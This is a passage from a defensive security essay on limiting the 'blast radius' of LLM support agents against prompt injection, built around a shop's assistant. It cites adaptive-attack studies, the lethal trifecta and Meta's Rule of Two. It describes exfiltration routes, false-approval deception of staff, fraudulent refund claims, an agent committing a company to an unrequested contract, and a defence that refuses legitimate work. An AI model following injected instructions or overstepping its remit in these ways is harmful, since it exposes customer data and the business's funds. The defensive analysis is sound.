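Leaving the injection out of the cut means designing the system as if an injection will succeed. The argument for doing this has three premises:

1. No known defence stops every adaptive attack on the model.
2. The harm from a successful injection is limited by what the assistant can reach.
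3. Developers can reduce that reach at a bearable cost.

The conclusion is that developers should cut reach first, before they work on making the model harder to fool.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar position. David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a complete fix. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected them. A decade of breaches led to better defaults, and the flaw is now rare. He fears a similar wave of breaches as developers add language models to most applications.

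He therefore recommends putting more effort into using ordinary code to limit the system's actions, instead of relying only on keeping malicious text away from the model. He is wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. He is also wary of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests it may not be a good use for a language model.

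The three premises alone don't justify the word "first" in the conclusion, because a developer also has to know that limiting reach provides more protection than the same effort spent on the model. The shop's figures for 20 tickets favour restricting look-ups over halving the injection rate, provided that route B is unlikely to be open, and removing access to the secrets store closes that route.

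### Do any defences stop every adaptive attack?

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker that learned from each response made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that didn't fail was a filter in the application's own code, which checked each response before the user received it and allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

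The filter's success means the first premise must be limited to defences that depend on the model's judgement. It also supports the conclusion, because an output filter limits where data can go even after the model has followed the attacker's instructions. But the shop couldn't rely on such a filter alone, because on route B the records leave through a pipeline job and never appear in the assistant's replies.

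Newer models are much harder to attack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fall for fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's public competition. The Google DeepMind researchers then tested seven models with a stronger automated attacker, using 100 scenarios in which injected text was meant to make an agent call a harmless tool unrelated to its task.

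The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood every attempt in 87 scenarios when the attacker had 150 tries, and in 66 when it had up to 320. Gemini 3.6 Flash and three leading open-weight models each withstood the full series in only one scenario. Gemini 4 Argon resisted all or nearly all attacks by weaker Gemini models, and its failures came against another copy of itself. A good test result may therefore become outdated when a more capable attacker appears, even if the defending model stays the same.

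These figures probably overstate the danger to a finished product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that normally surround the Gemini models, and a model that takes a harmless action might refuse a harmful one. In a smaller test with the protections on, their attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of 80 scenarios, using at most 25 attempts in each. They conclude that developers should not rely only on hardening the model.

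A critic could accept all this and still object that a defence doesn't have to be perfect. If an injection works 0.2% of the time and the shop blocks a sender after five suspicious tickets, the attacker has about a 1% chance of success. David C notes that an attacker usually has to refine an attack, so a defender who logs failed tool calls may notice the attacker early.

Some attackers don't care which company they rob. An attacker who sent one malicious ticket to each of 1,000 similar shops would succeed at two of them on average, and no shop would see a second attempt. Model resistance and monitoring are still worth having, and they may be enough for an assistant that can do little damage, but they are a poor reason to leave 200,000 customer records within an assistant's reach.

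### Is the harm limited to what the assistant can reach?

If blast radius means everything an attacker could actually do, the second premise is true by definition. In practice, developers have only a list of possible actions they worked out from the system's settings, and the harm can exceed what is on that list.

One reason is that isolation can fail, as it did with Amazon's supposedly isolated code interpreter. An attacker who escaped from the shop's container might find other credentials on the machine that runs it. The engineers can reduce this risk by keeping valuable credentials off that machine and not depending on a single boundary.

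People can also act on bad output. Suppose the assistant suggests resolutions to the shop's staff, and a ticket leads it to report falsely that a manager has approved a large refund. An employee then pays the refund, although the assistant never had permission to issue one. The analyst can add the employee to the attack graph, as with the engineer who might grant the container access to the database.

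OpenAI recommends identifying an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome the agent can cause before someone or something else makes an independent decision. The employee's decision is independent only if she checks the manager's approval in a record that the assistant can't write to.

An analyst can miss a harm even with an accurate list of permissions. OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices and detects that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse. Both the supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing the subscription would commit the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. To find such harms, the analyst has to ask how a payment would affect the business as well as whether the agent can make it.

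These objections weaken the claim that a computed list is a firm upper limit. But the reason for cutting reach still holds, because an attacker who deceives an employee or escapes from a container gains less if they can then access fewer credentials and records.

### The lethal trifecta

Developers can't trace every path before each new tool is connected, so some use simpler rules. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all three of the following:

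- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally

With all three, an attacker can steal the data, as in the tool chains that Zhao and colleagues built. Willison names 17 products and features in which researchers had found such attacks since April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. Users who combine tools from several suppliers can't depend on a vendor to do this, so Willison advises them to avoid combining all three. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security "95% is very much a failing grade".

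The shop's assistant has all three, and restricting look-ups alone would not change that. The script tool could still read the secrets store and return its contents to the model, which could copy them into a reply. Once the engineers also remove access to the store, the only private data the assistant can reach belongs to the ticket's sender.

The trifecta covers only data theft, and a reviewer who checks only the assistant's own tools may miss even that. Suppose the shop removed the reply tool, so the assistant could only write notes for staff. Route B would still work because the pipeline job can reach the internet, even though the assistant would seem to have no way of communicating externally. An attacker who controlled that job could also delete the database and its backups without sending any data out.

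### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and covers more kinds of harm. Its three properties are:

- [A] The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of three properties in a session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example through human approval. A travel assistant reads web pages and has the user's private details, so Meta would have the user confirm each booking. A research assistant that can send requests to any website would run in a browser without the user's logins.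 A coding agent with access to production systems would read only material from trusted authors.

The shop's assistant has all three properties, so the engineers have three ways to comply:

| Property to remove | What the shop would do | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| [A] Untrustworthy inputs | Accept tickets only from trusted people | The assistant can't serve the public |
| [B] Sensitive systems and private data | Restrict look-ups and remove access to the secrets store | The assistant can still answer ordinary tickets |
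| [C] Changes and external communication | Have a person approve every reply, and remove the script tool | Replies take longer, and the model can still read other customers' records |

Removing [B] produces the same two controls as the cut if "private" means private from whoever wrote the untrusted text. That reading makes more sense than a strict one, which would count the sender's own orders as private data. The assistant would then need approval for every reply, even though it could tell customers only about their own purchases. Property [B] also doesn't distinguish between access to one record and access to 200,000.

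The rule applies to one session at a time, which leaves a gap when agents share text. The assistant's ticket summaries can contain a customer's instruction, so an operations agent that reads them might seem to have only [B] and [C] when it also has [A].

An agent can also cause serious damage by mistake while complying with the rule. The booking agent in the MATRA example cancelled paid bookings on its owner's instruction, which requires only [B] and [C]. Meta accepts that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it can fail if users confirm warnings without reading them. Meta presents the rule as an addition to giving each agent only the permissions it needs.

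### What narrower reach costs

The third premise is the hardest to defend for agents in general. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, say that tighter containment reduces both the blast radius and what an agent can do. They recommend the tightest limits that still allow the agent to finish its task. Human approval has a drawback too, because people who see too many requests begin to approve them automatically. Huang and Zhou suggest having software block dangerous actions, allow low-risk ones, and send only the rest to a person. They don't report any measurements of how well this works.

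*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests eight defences on tasks in which the right action depends on something the agent reads along the way, such as a file that determines which of two steps comes next. The table gives the time and input text each defence required, as a percentage of what the undefended agent used.

| Defence | What it does | Time | Input text |
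|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 105% | 107% |
| Delimiters | Marks where untrusted text begins and ends | 94% | 97% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the untrusted text | 97% | 101% |
| Instruction defence | Warns the model in its prompt | 95% | 103% |
| Tool Filter | Reduces the set of tools available | 84% | 77% |
| Task Shield | Checks whether each action serves the user's task | 311% | 178% |
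| MELON | Compares the agent's actions with those from a second run | 192% | 213% |
| Progent | Enforces a policy on tool calls | 79% | 104% |

None of the eight defences was secure, useful and fast at once. The four that only changed the text added almost no overhead but gave little protection. Progent and MELON nearly eliminated attacks that switched the agent to an unauthorised tool. But Progent scored below 0.3 out of 1 for completing legitimate tasks, and Wang and colleagues attribute its speed to refusing work early. The tests used only GPT-4o mini, an old model, so the success rates may not apply to newer ones, though the overhead of running extra checks is more likely to.

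In the same tests, the defences did little against attacks that changed the details of a permitted action or gave the agent false facts. If the shop's assistant could refund lost parcels, for example, a customer could falsely claim that a parcel was lost. The assistant's permissions would allow the refund, and the ticket wouldn't need to contain any instruction to the model. The shop would have to check the courier's records or limit the size of refunds.

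CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, takes a stricter approach. A planner receives only the trusted request and writes the steps. A code interpreter then runs the plan, and outside text can't change the plan. If the shop's plan for every ticket were "look up the sender's orders, draft a reply, send it to the sender", an injected instruction couldn't add a call to the script tool, though it might still affect the wording of the reply.

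This protection limits the tasks the agent can do. Of 41 published defences, Wang and colleagues count 34, including CaMeL, that can't handle tasks where the next action depends on what the agent finds, though they didn't test CaMeL themselves. For example, if a customer wants to cancel one order and change the address on another, the planner can't know which steps are needed without reading the ticket. The shop could write a few fixed plans and let the model choose between them. An injection could then trigger the wrong plan but not create a new one.

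The best defence of the third premise is that the drawback of restricting a permission depends on which permission it is. Removing one that no task uses, such as the support assistant's access to the secrets store, doesn't make the assistant less useful. Restricting look-ups makes a little more work for staff, who will have to help customers who write from a different email address or ask about a gift that someone else bought. Both controls are clearly worthwhile, and the shop can put them in place before it knows how often its model follows an injected instruction.

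Limiting reach is harder for a personal agent. Its owner may want it to read every email, remember private details and act without asking, so any serious limit would remove something the owner values. Protection then has to depend more on the model's resistance to attack and on approval of the few actions the owner couldn't undo. Some owners may decide, as David C suggests, that the remaining risk is too high.

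The shop also has to decide whether to keep the script tool. With the secrets store out of reach, an attacker who uses the tool gains very little. But the tool would still let strangers run programs inside the cloud account, and an engineer who later gave the container another permission could open a new route without realising it. If the assistant rarely needs to run a script, the shop should remove the tool.
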